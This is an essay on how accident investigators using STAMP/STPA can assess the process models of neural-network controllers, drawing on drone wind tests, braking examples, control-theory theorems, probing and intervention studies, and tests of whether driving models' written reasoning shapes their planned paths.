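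The interfaces make a process model much easier to find. *UniSTPA* lists an inaccurate prediction of whether other vehicles will change lanes as one of its unsafe control actions. In an ordinary STAMP analysis, the unsafe control action would be the steering or braking command, and the wrong prediction would be a process model flaw that helps explain the command. If the system logs its predictions, an investigator can compare them with what the other cars did. A network without such an interface has no labelled prediction to log.

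### Behaviour under test

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, study the network's behavior without diagramming its internal control structure. Their example is a simulated drone that has to deliver a package in a forest. They divide the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train one network for the whole mission, test it on separate phases, and then change the conditions.

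The published results are for obstacle avoidance. In the wind tests, the drone had to fly from one side of a tree to a point on the other side.

| Wind speed | Success rate | 95% interval, for 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues report 20 runs each for still air and 9 m/s, and the other percentages are consistent with 20 runs. The intervals in the last column, from a standard calculation, show roughly which true success rates are plausible given the results.

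The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is almost certainly real, because a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the two success rates were equal. The drop between 9 and 18 m/s could easily be chance, because equal success rates would produce a gap of that size about half the time. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. Showing with 95% confidence that the drone's failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

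Senczyszyn and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. The drone failed one run in 20 at that wind speed, and the true failure rate could be as high as one in four. The success rate also doesn't measure the hazard, which they define as violating the minimum separation of 0.25 metres from an obstacle. The drone did this even in still air, where they counted every run as a success.

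With this representation, the analyst would write "not established" under "process model" and add the test results. For example, the drone got past a single tree in 20 of 20 runs in still air and in 11 of 20 in wind of 9 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures in wind mainly to avoidance actions that were too weak or too strong. This attribution describes the unsafe control action but doesn't explain it. Even "avoidance action" is the analyst's description, because the network outputs flight commands, none of them labelled "avoid".

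The results fit several explanations. The drone had a laser scanner, satellite positioning and a motion sensor, none of which measures wind directly, so the network may have lacked necessary feedback. Its commands may have suited still air. The motors may have been too weak. The mission limits the drone to 15 m/s, and if this limit applies to airspeed, no controller could hold the drone in place against an 18 m/s wind. An investigator could test the motors by flying the same simulated drone with a conventional controller designed for wind. If the drone then gets past the tree, the motors are strong enough. It is harder to determine how much behaviour can reveal about an internal model.

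Testing the phases separately can also miss accidents that begin in one phase and end in another. In the obstacle tests, the drone always starts at a fixed distance from the tree. On a real delivery, it might leave the previous phase too fast or at a bad angle.

### Weights as assumptions about dynamics

To fix the failures, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training at each wind level and a larger penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results to later work. Extra training in wind will help only if the current weights are badly suited to wind. The STPA handbook's footnote on tuning constants suggests how to describe poorly suited weights in STAMP's terms.

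The constants that Leveson and Thomas count as beliefs about dynamics belong to a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It calculates its command from the error e, the gap between the target and the measurement:

command = K₁ × e + K₂ × (the error accumulated so far) + K₃ × (the rate of change of e)

Engineers tune the three constants to suit the process. The formula has no terms for mass, delay or speed of response, but constants that work well on one process can be dangerous on another.

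A simplified version with only the first constant, K, shows why. Suppose that each unit of command moves the process g units towards the target before the next measurement. The error after one step is then:

new error = (1 − gK) × old error

An engineer who assumes g is 1 might choose K = 0.8, which would remove 80% of the error at each step. If g is really 3, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. An error of 10 becomes −14, then 19.6, then −27.4, and its size keeps growing until the process reaches some physical limit.

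In this sense, K contains an assumption about the process. The error shrinks only if gK is between 0 and 2, so K = 0.8 works only if g is below 2.5. But nobody can work out the engineer's assumption from K alone, because K also depends on how quickly the engineer decided to correct errors. Another engineer might take g to be 0.5, decide that removing 40% of the error at each step is enough, and choose the same constant.

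Someone could reasonably object that K is part of the control algorithm and that the engineer, not the controller, had the false process model. Leveson and Thomas say only that tuning problems "can be captured" under the process model, not that they must be. For a PID controller, this classification hardly matters because the engineer will retune it either way.

The footnote's reasoning also applies to neural networks, though Leveson and Thomas don't extend it to them. Training a policy network in a simulator adjusts its weights until its commands successfully control the simulated process. The weights then suit that process's mass, delays and wind, although no individual weight has to correspond to any of them.

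Without limits, this idea would count every bad command as a process-model flaw, as the 2011 definition does. To prevent this, the analyst should have to name the property of the process that differed from training and show that the network controls the process safely when only that property is returned to its training value.

The drone results partly meet both conditions. The property is wind. In still air, the drone got past the tree every time, although it still flew too close. An analyst could write: "Assumed dynamics: the network's commands suit still air better than wind. Training included too little wind, and success fell from 20 of 20 runs in still air to 11 of 20 at 9 m/s." The analyst would still have to rule out weak motors and missing feedback as causes.

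The simulator's settings, which have labels and units, would be better evidence. A settings file with the wind speed set to zero documents an assumption about the process that the developers either chose or failed to notice. If the network learned from recordings of human pilots or drivers, the investigator would have to measure the range of conditions in the recordings.

Fixed weights can't supply a state estimate, because they stay the same throughout a flight and can't record where the tree is at a given moment. If the network holds that information, it must be in the activations, where analysts can look for it with probes. An analyst could treat a steady wind either as part of how the drone responds to commands or as a current condition that the controller should have estimated from the drone's drift. Only the first could be an assumption stored in the weights, so the report should specify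 which the analyst means.

### The developers' process model

Many of these explanations lead back to developers, who trained the wingman's network without its safety constraints, chose too large a stride, or trained the drone with too little wind. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) starts with the developers. It analyses a system in which large language models call other software. Data scientists are the controller, modifying the language models is the control action, and the models are part of the controlled process.

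This analysis can treat the language model as a closed box, because the relevant process model is the data scientists' understanding of how the modified model will behave. An investigator can establish that from interviews, test results and release notes, as with any other human controller. If the drone crashed into a tree, the equivalent entry for its developers might be that they assumed tests in still air represented conditions on the delivery route.

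This entry belongs in the report, but it can't replace an entry for the network. In the 9 m/s tests, the network got past the tree 11 times and failed nine times, though the developers, weights and wind level were the same in every run. A false assumption about wind can explain why failures became common, but not why those nine runs failed and the other 11 didn't. An investigator would need the observations and commands from each run, and probably the activations, to explain that difference.

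## Does controlling well require a model?

An investigator who can't find a process model inside a policy network could still argue that there must be one:

1. A controller needs a model of a process to control it effectively.
2. The network controls the process effectively.
3. The network therefore contains a model, and errors in that model can explain accidents.

If the argument worked, the investigator could report a flawed process model without looking inside the network. Theorems support the first premise, but they prove only a weaker claim.

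A simple crash helps to test the argument. Suppose engineers train a network to brake for stationary obstacles, using only dry roads. With the brakes fully on, a car needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, μ is the friction between the tyres and the road, and g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s with friction of 0.7, the car needs about 29 metres to stop. The network starts braking 35 metres from the obstacle, so the car stops 6 metres short of it. On a wet road with friction of 0.35, the car needs about 58 metres. The network still starts braking at 35 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h.

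Did the network contain a false model of the road's friction?

### The model condition

The first premise comes from Leveson's 2011 book, which lists four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, and be able to observe it. The fourth is the model condition: "The controller must be (or contain) a model of the system." She takes the list from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

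Something can be a model of a system without containing a model of it. A key mirrors the pins of its lock, so in a loose sense it is a model of the lock, but it contains no estimate of whether the door is locked. An accident investigator needs a model that the controller contains, because a controller can hold the wrong value for something only if it holds a value for it at all. When Leveson returns to the subject a chapter later, she keeps only this kind of model and writes that every controller must contain one.

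Building in a model of the process is good advice for engineers who design controllers by hand, and an investigator can usually check whether they followed it. The premise that controlling well requires a model covers a trained network only if it is true of effective controllers in general.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove something like this is by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system that produces events, a regulator that responds with actions, and an outcome that depends on both. They count regulation as successful when the outcome is as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

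H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum covers all outcomes. H is 1 if two outcomes are equally likely and 0 if one outcome is certain. An optimal regulator makes H as small as possible.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each system event with one fixed action. Suppose a regulator sometimes brakes and sometimes coasts in response to the same event, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. It isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring whichever one is already more common. An optimal regulator can therefore mix only actions that lead to the same outcome, and always using one of them is simpler and doesn't change the outcome.

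They call this rule a model of the system, but in STAMP's terms it is much closer to a control algorithm. The rule "If the road is clear, coast; if it is blocked, brake" counts as a model of the road in their sense, although it contains no estimate of anything.

"Always brake" counts too, because a car with its brakes jammed on ends every trip in the same way, so its entropy is zero, and it responds to every event with the same action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could assign one action to every state. Low entropy doesn't mean good control either, since a car that hits every obstacle is predictable too.

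The theorem is also narrower than its title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, even in their sense, and call these unnecessarily complex. They note that "model" can be defined in so many ways that someone could seem to prove almost anything by choosing the right definition. I doubt that many people who cite the title have Conant and Ashby's definition in mind.

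### A repair that needs memory

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that the theorem's 1970 proof shows only that a simple optimal regulator behaves like one that works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator might not work out the state at all. The proof also gives the regulator the true state as its input, so there is nothing to work out. A regulator that just copied its input to its output could count as a model.

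Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding memory. The regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, receives more information, and then acts. For example, a car might pass standing water and come to an obstacle ten seconds later. He shows that the summary must be a model if four conditions hold:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to store information from the first stage until it acts.
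- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can present many different decisions, so that any difference in what the regulator should expect about the system would change the best action in at least one of them.

The summary then has to carry the same information as a probability for every possible state of the system. These probabilities are the belief state that a tracker calculates, so Wentworth's regulator contains a state estimate.

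The braking network doesn't meet the conditions. It brakes too late on wet roads, so its decisions aren't the best possible, and if it handles each image separately, it stores nothing between images. Even a better network might not need a full estimate of friction. If it could start braking only at 35 or 70 metres, it wouldn't need to distinguish a friction coefficient of 0.7 from one of 0.8 at 20 m/s, because 35 metres is enough to stop in both cases.

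An investigator can still use these conditions to decide where to look for a state estimate. A network is a good candidate if it has limited memory, performs many tasks nearly perfectly, and needs old information to do them, but a poor one if it turns single images into brake commands.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stronger result for a narrower class of systems. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, and Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, studied linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. They proved that a controller that removes the error over time, even if the system's parameters change slightly, needs feedback of the quantity it regulates. It must also contain a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to follow or cancel.

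Suppose a car on cruise control climbs a steady slope and needs 10 extra units of throttle to hold its speed. If the controller multiplies the speed error by 5, it produces those 10 units only while the car is 2 km/h too slow, so the car stays 2 km/h too slow for the whole hill. The PID controller described earlier also has a term for accumulated error, which keeps growing until the error is gone and then holds the throttle where it is.

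The accumulator is the internal model. Without new errors, its value stays constant, like the slope it has to cancel. If the hill steepens at a steady rate, one accumulator isn't enough, and the car settles slightly below its target speed. An investigator could fairly call that a process-model flaw, because the controller suits a constant slope and this slope was changing. An engineer could also identify the part responsible.

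This is the clearest case of a necessary model, but it is a model of the slope, not of the car or its tyres. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, calls the source of such signals the "exosystem", or outside world. He notes that earlier formal versions of the principle covered only specialised settings, mainly linear systems and certain nonlinear ones, and he aims to develop one using only sets and functions.

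The linear theorem doesn't cover the braking network, because neural networks generally aren't linear. Tyres aren't either, because once they reach the limit of their grip, more brake pressure doesn't slow the car any faster. The theorem also concerns errors that disappear over time, whereas the car has to stop once, within a fixed distance.

### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that sufficiently general agents must have an internal model of the world. For these agents, the proof contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

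"World model" has several meanings in AI. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the things the term can refer to. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability that the environment moves from one state to another after a given action. This corresponds to the assumed dynamics in a STAMP process model, without the state estimate.

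They make several assumptions:

- The environment has a limited number of states, and the agent can see the current one.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities don't change over time, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

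The proof shows how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a warehouse robot skids when it brakes on a certain patch of floor. They have the robot brake there 100 times and let it choose between two goals: skid at most r times, or skid more than r times. A capable robot pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches about 20, the probability of a skid is about 20%.

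If P is the true probability and P̂ is the recovered one, the error is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a skid probability of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, the limit falls from 0.19 if the robot can handle goals with 11 steps to 0.06 if it can handle goals with 101. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must have learned the dynamics more accurately.

The recovered model can miss rare events. If the robot skids 1% of the time, the error limit for 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the model could put the chance of a skid at zero. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not need to learn such transitions at all, but these are often the ones that matter in an accident.

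The method can be more accurate than the error limit guarantees. In a test in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the limit guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem exempts short-horizon agents, which try only to reach a desired state with their next action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Similarly, if braking slows a car more than coasting at every level of friction, an agent can choose correctly between them without any information about friction.

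The braking network isn't strictly short-horizon, since stopping takes several seconds. But it has only one goal, so an investigator can't test it with a choice between skidding often and skidding rarely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents than the original theorem required. Such agents are closer to real controllers, but an investigator can still learn very little this way from a network with one fixed task.

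Two other limits would matter even for a general agent. Richens and colleagues prove that a model can be calculated from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses that model to choose actions. Their method also recovers the environment's true dynamics, with some error, while an accident investigator wants the controller's version of them, which may be false. The method can recover that version if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, but this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the investigator was trying to show.

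### A model that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every successful regulator, including very simple ones. This generality requires a notion of model that depends partly on the person describing the regulator.

Virgo and colleagues start with pairs, each made up of one state of the controller and one state of its environment. A good regulator has at least one set of pairs in which every pair is acceptable and leads to another pair in the set, so nothing bad ever happens. For each state of the controller, an observer can list the environment states that appear with it and treat that list as what the controller "believes" about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these lists change consistently as new sensor readings arrive, much as a careful person would rule out possibilities.

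Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road and the network is not braking. An observer could interpret this as a belief that there is no obstacle within 35 metres. When an obstacle comes closer than that, the network brakes and the attributed belief changes.

Under the same theorem, a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so an observer can interpret it as permanently believing that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and don't recommend taking them seriously. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme. The detective's state depends closely on what has happened, so the attributed beliefs are much more informative about those events.

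The observer has to choose where the controller ends, what its goal is, and how it pursues that goal. Different choices can lead to different models. Virgo and colleagues argue that it generally makes no sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the answer comes from outside the system, such as from the designer's intentions.

This theorem is about regulators that succeed, but it can still apply after an accident because the environment in the theorem doesn't have to be the real one. The braking network would have succeeded on a dry road, so an observer can attribute a dry-road model to it and say that the network then used that model on a wet road. This is the best theoretical support I know of for explaining a network's accident by its process model.

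The network's behaviour at this speed fits too many models. Braking from 20 m/s at 35 metres is enough on any road with friction of at least about 0.58, so the observer could attribute a model with friction of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9. An agent that succeeds at many different goals fits far fewer models, which is why Richens and colleagues can recover actual probabilities.

### Wrong friction or wrong threshold?

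The investigator can calculate the true friction from the crash record. The car slowed from 20 to 12.6 m/s over 35 metres, a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s². Dividing by g gives a friction coefficient of 0.35. The investigator then needs to know what friction the network assumed, if it assumed any.

Imagine that an ordinary program had controlled the brakes. It contains an assumed friction, calculates the stopping distance from it, and starts braking when the obstacle is within some multiple of that distance. Several versions of this program would have produced the same crash:

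| Assumed friction | Calculated stopping distance | Multiple | Braking starts at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 29 m | 1.2 | 35 m |
| 0.58 | 35 m | 1.0 | 35 m |
| 0.35 | 58 m | 0.6 | 35 m |

The program in the top row has a flawed process model. Its braking rule is sensible and includes a 20% margin, but the friction value it assumes is wrong for a wet road. The program in the bottom row has the right friction value but a bad control algorithm, which doesn't brake until the car has only 60% of the distance it needs to stop. The record is consistent with either flaw.

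Trying other speeds wouldn't distinguish the three programs. At any given speed, the starting distance depends only on the multiple divided by the assumed friction, and this ratio is about 1.7 in every row. At 10 m/s, all three start braking about 9 metres away. An investigator could tell them apart by reading the code, but a network may have no separate values for friction and the multiple.

The same problem arises in decision theory, where researchers fit beliefs and preferences to observed choices. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to fit a world model even to a policy that acts at random, although acting at random doesn't require one.

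Tests of behaviour can still rule out some explanations. If the network starts braking at 35 metres when the car is doing only 10 m/s, it is probably using something close to a fixed distance, and all three programs are poor descriptions of it. The investigator could also make a simulated road look wet instead of dry, without changing anything else. If the network then brakes earlier, its commands depend on visible water, which makes it more plausible that it estimates something related to friction. If its braking doesn't change, the test gives no evidence that it uses the road's appearance.

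Engineers may not need to settle the question before they repair the car. Doubling the threshold to 70 metres would have prevented this crash, but the car would then brake much too early on dry roads. The controller needs feedback that differs between dry and wet roads to brake at 35 metres on dry ones and 70 on wet ones. If the camera can't show the difference, extra training on wet roads can't teach the network to tell the two apart, and the car needs another sensor. So the investigator should find out what feedback was available, whether or not the network had a value for friction.

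### What an investigator can write

The original argument's second premise is also flawed, because the network controlled the car effectively on dry roads but failed on the wet one. The argument could therefore show at most that the network contained a model suited to dry roads, and none of the theorems establishes that this network held any value for friction.

The theorems do justify looking for a model, especially in a network that succeeds at many long tasks in varied conditions. They can't replace the evidence from looking. For this crash, the entry under "process model" could be:

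It is not established that controlling well requires a model. At 20 m/s, the network started braking 35 metres from the obstacle. Stopping in that distance requires a friction coefficient of about 0.58 or higher, but the coefficient was 0.35. The network had been trained only on dry roads.

The second sentence describes how well the commands suited different roads, and this evidence supports no stronger claim about the weights. If the training simulator's settings file gives friction as 0.7, that value belongs in the entry for the developers. Measurements inside the network might later justify replacing "not established" with something more specific.

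The investigator can leave that part open and continue with the rest of the analysis. They can report that the network's braking distance was too short for a wet road without first deciding whether a false model caused it.

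## Evidence from inside the network

An investigator can often rerun a neural network to see whether it makes the same mistake again, which isn't possible with a human pilot. If the company kept the weights and the car logged the network's inputs, the investigator can run the network on those inputs as often as necessary, change one thing at a time, and read every activation.

It is easy to claim too much from such tests. For the car that braked too late on a wet road, an investigator might make any of these claims:

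- Someone can decode from the network's activations whether the road is wet.
- That information influences the brake command.
- An error in that information explains why the car braked too late.

An investigator needs separate evidence for each of the three claims before listing an error in the state estimate as a cause.

### Replaying the crash

The investigator should start by running the stored network on the logged inputs and checking that its commands match those in the log. If they don't, the company may have supplied a later version of the weights, the car may have compressed the images before storing them, or the network may have carried activations forward from before the log begins. Until the commands match, the investigator may be testing a different controller from the one that was driving the car when it crashed.

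Some policies also use random numbers. A diffusion planner, for example, starts with random noise and refines it into a path, so it can plan different paths from the same image. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested such a planner with fixed random numbers, so that any difference between two runs came from the input. If the car didn't log its random numbers, the investigator can run the network many times and report how often it gives the unsafe command.

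A replay can't show what would have happened after a different command. If the car had braked a second earlier, its camera would have recorded different images from then on. Investigators need a calculation or a simulator to find out whether earlier braking would have prevented the crash.

### Changing the input

Yang and colleagues tested six driving policies that plan a path for the next few seconds, using 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. Each policy received every scene in three versions: as recorded, with the pedestrian erased, and darkened to look like night. The darkened version is a comparison, because darkening changes the image a lot but gives the car little reason to take a different path.

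They also checked the edits with an independent detector, which found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 8.5% of the erased versions and 89.9% of the darkened ones. Erasing a pedestrian leaves a patch of invented background, so they pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches moved the plans only 5–17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did.

Erasing the pedestrian changed the plan more than darkening the image did in only 4–23% of scenes, depending on the policy. On a second set of images, three of the policies planned to drive faster in the dark, one by 37%.

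The car was standing still in most of the Singapore recordings, so the right plan was usually not to move. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the policies' speed input set to 4 or 8 m/s. Across all speeds, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian walked in 787 cases. The pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). A false speed can contradict the images, but the rate at the recorded speeds was about the same, at one case in 53.

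An investigator can erase the pedestrian from the recorded input for the last few seconds before a crash and run the network again. If the brake command doesn't change, the pedestrian had no effect on it. This finding is useful and requires no claim about activations, but it doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and didn't brake in response.

If the investigator rebuilds the crash in a simulator, the network might give the same command there for a different reason. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 2,126 pairs of real road images and simulated copies. For each image, a program searched for small pixel changes that would push a network's output to a chosen value. The outputs tested were a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The researchers then measured how much of the change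 fell on each kind of object or surface, such as road, buildings and sky.

Terrain, walls and sky mattered more to the steering output in the simulated images, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings mattered less. However, the steering result is the least reliable of the three. In a check of 50 searches per output, the typical steering search ended 0.40 from its target value, but success required ending within 0.08. The typical searches for the other two outputs ended within 0.01. Safaei and colleagues treat these maps as approximations, and the maps describe parts of the image, not variables inside the network. They are still a good reason to compare real and simulated inputs before trusting a reconstruction.

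### What a probe can show

An investigator can look for a variable inside the network with a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the activations. If the variable is whether a road is wet, the investigator would run the network on images of roads known to be wet or dry, record the activations, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

Studies of board games made this method popular. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in Othello games. The network received only lists of moves, yet a probe could recover the pieces on the board from its activations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that probes gave different results when a later study described the same board relative to whose turn it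 was. A probe may therefore fail only because the investigator described the variable in the wrong way. For example, a probe for the friction coefficient could fail even though a probe for "wet or dry" would work.

A probe can also succeed when the variable has no effect on the command. Suppose the braking network calculates two internal numbers. A rises as an obstacle gets closer, and B is high when the road looks wet. The later layers brake when A is above 0.65 and multiply B by zero. At 20 m/s, the network might then behave like this:

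| Road | Distance to obstacle | A | B | Probe's reading | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 50 m | 0.2 | 0.1 | dry | coast |
| Dry | 30 m | 0.8 | 0.1 | dry | brake |
| Wet | 50 m | 0.2 | 0.9 | wet | coast |
| Wet | 30 m | 0.8 | 0.9 | wet | brake |

The probe is right every time, but the network gives the same commands on both roads. In the third row the car should already be braking, because it needs about 58 metres to stop. B may exist only because reflections on a wet road affect the early layers, whether or not the later layers use the result.

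Even an untrained network passes some information about its input from layer to layer, so an investigator should train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe does equally well, training didn't put the information there. Another control is a probe trained on the raw input. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this control on driving policies trained with recorded traffic. The probes predicted which square of an 8 × 8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and did better with activations than with raw inputs.

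In simulated collisions involving a policy trained to imitate human drivers, the probe's signal for the area near the car became strong only in the last 10 time steps, or one second, before impact. A policy trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to give much data. This timing is more useful to an investigator than an average accuracy because it suggests when the information became available. However, each grid square is 12.5 metres wide, which is too large to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

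A probe also has to work in the conditions of the crash. If the investigator trains it on daytime images and it gives the wrong answer for a crash at night, either the network's information was wrong or the probe doesn't work at night. Testing the probe on other night images, including some in which the network braked correctly, can help show which.

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar method to predict a driving policy's failures from its internal activity, without changing the policy. This could make a good alarm, but it shows only that the activity contains information that predicts failure, which the policy itself may not use.

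### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues shows how misleading a good probe result can be. They trained a network to give turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections, using shortest routes as examples. On new trips, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, compared with 10% for a probe of an untrained network.

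They then compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Both routes in a pair leave the same onward routes open, so a network that relied on the current position and a correct street map would allow the same ones after either. The network allowed the same onward routes only about 10% of the time. Although the position was in the activations, the network's directions also depended on how the taxi had got there.

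Detours made the network's taxi routes much less reliable. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. A larger network trained on random routes still produced valid routes every time with 10% of its turns replaced. The probe scored 99% on this larger network and 91% on the fragile one, so its accuracy was little indication of how differently they handled detours.

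In STAMP's terms, the taxi's position is the state estimate and the street map is the assumed dynamics. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested the dynamics more directly by training a network on simulated planetary orbits. It accurately predicted the planets' positions, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational forces involved. If its predictions had rested on Newton's laws, it should have generalized correctly from these examples, but it predicted forces poorly, and its predictions followed different, nonsensical laws for different samples. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that this kind of failure persisted with up to 20 billion tokens of training data.

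A good driving record in ordinary conditions therefore doesn't show that the network's assumed dynamics are correct. The orbit test is hard to apply to a crash, however, because its extra training changes the network's weights. The test measures what a copy of the network learns easily, which may differ from what the original used to produce a particular command.

### Changing the activations

To test influence, the investigator can change the activations while the network is running and observe the command. One way is to push them in the direction that a probe has learned. If a probe calculates a score from a list of activations g, using weights w and a constant b, then:

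old score = w·g + b

new score = w·(g + αw) + b = old score + α|w|²

Here w·g is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the size of the change. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, |w|² is 1, so an α of 2 raises the score by 2. The probe's reading changes whether or not the network uses that information, so only a change in the later layers, and above all in the command, counts as evidence that it does.

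Jeon and colleagues used this method to change the information about one nearby vehicle. In some scenes they moved that vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. They then used another probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for a model that predicts traffic. This is good evidence that information about other vehicles reaches the part of the network that carries the plan.

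It is weaker evidence about control, because a decoded plan isn't a steering or braking command. The counts also don't show how often a random change of the same size would have altered the plan. An investigator should try random changes, as well as changes to something irrelevant, such as the colour of a parked car. If these alter the command as often as the targeted change does, the network may simply be sensitive to any disturbance. The altered activations should also stay within the range that the network normally produces. Setting A to 50 in the braking network would reveal little about how the network behaves when A is between 0 and 1.

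### Explaining one command

In the braking table, changing B never changes the command, but raising A from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the car brake. This happens even in the third row, where the road is wet, the obstacle is 50 metres away, and A was already correct. In that row, the intervention makes the car brake by inserting a false distance, so it doesn't show that an error in A caused the crash.

Now suppose the network hits an obstacle on a dry road. The replay shows that when the obstacle was 30 metres away, A was still 0.2 instead of its usual 0.8, and the command was to coast. When the investigator changes A to 0.8, the network brakes. Random changes of the same size leave the command at "coast". Stopping from 20 m/s on this road takes about 29 metres, so braking at 30 metres would have prevented the crash.

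Supporting the third claim requires showing that the value was wrong before the crash, that correcting it restores the safe command, that comparable changes don't, and that the safe command would have come in time to prevent the crash. The last condition is easy to forget. If A was correct until the obstacle was 20 metres away and the car was still coasting at that point, a later error in A couldn't explain the crash, because it was already too late to stop.

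Jeon and colleagues' corrections come closest to this test, but there were only 34 across the three models (16, 5 and 13), and the researchers judged the result by the decoded plan. An investigator would have to repeat the test on the actual command in the crash under investigation.

### Written reasoning

Some recent driving policies generate one or more sentences about the scene before they output a path. A log might contain "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", which looks like a state estimate that the investigator can copy directly into the report.

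Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They edited each model's text, let it plan a path from the edited version, and measured the average distance between the new path and the original. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from that distance. They also blanked the cameras to provide a sense of scale.

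| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually agrees with its path, but rewriting the decision in the text moves the path only slightly, so their agreement is poor evidence that the text caused the path. With Alpamayo-1.5, a false decision has more effect, but deleting the text has no more effect than paraphrasing it. The text can therefore influence the path but doesn't seem necessary for it. The same caution applies to activations, because a network may respond to an inserted value that it doesn't normally use.

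The direction results for the two Alpamayo models are no better than chance. They may understate how often the text and the path agree, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. If the text announces a small move to the right and the road bends left, the path can end on the left even though the car did what the text described.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that removing the text left the paths of two driving models almost unchanged, and concluded that current models produce the text alongside the path, not as a step towards it. The Alpamayo results suggest that this conclusion is too general. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some designs calculate the text and the path from the same visual features, but the path doesn't depend on the text. An investigator should check the design first, because editing the text in such a system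 can't affect the path.

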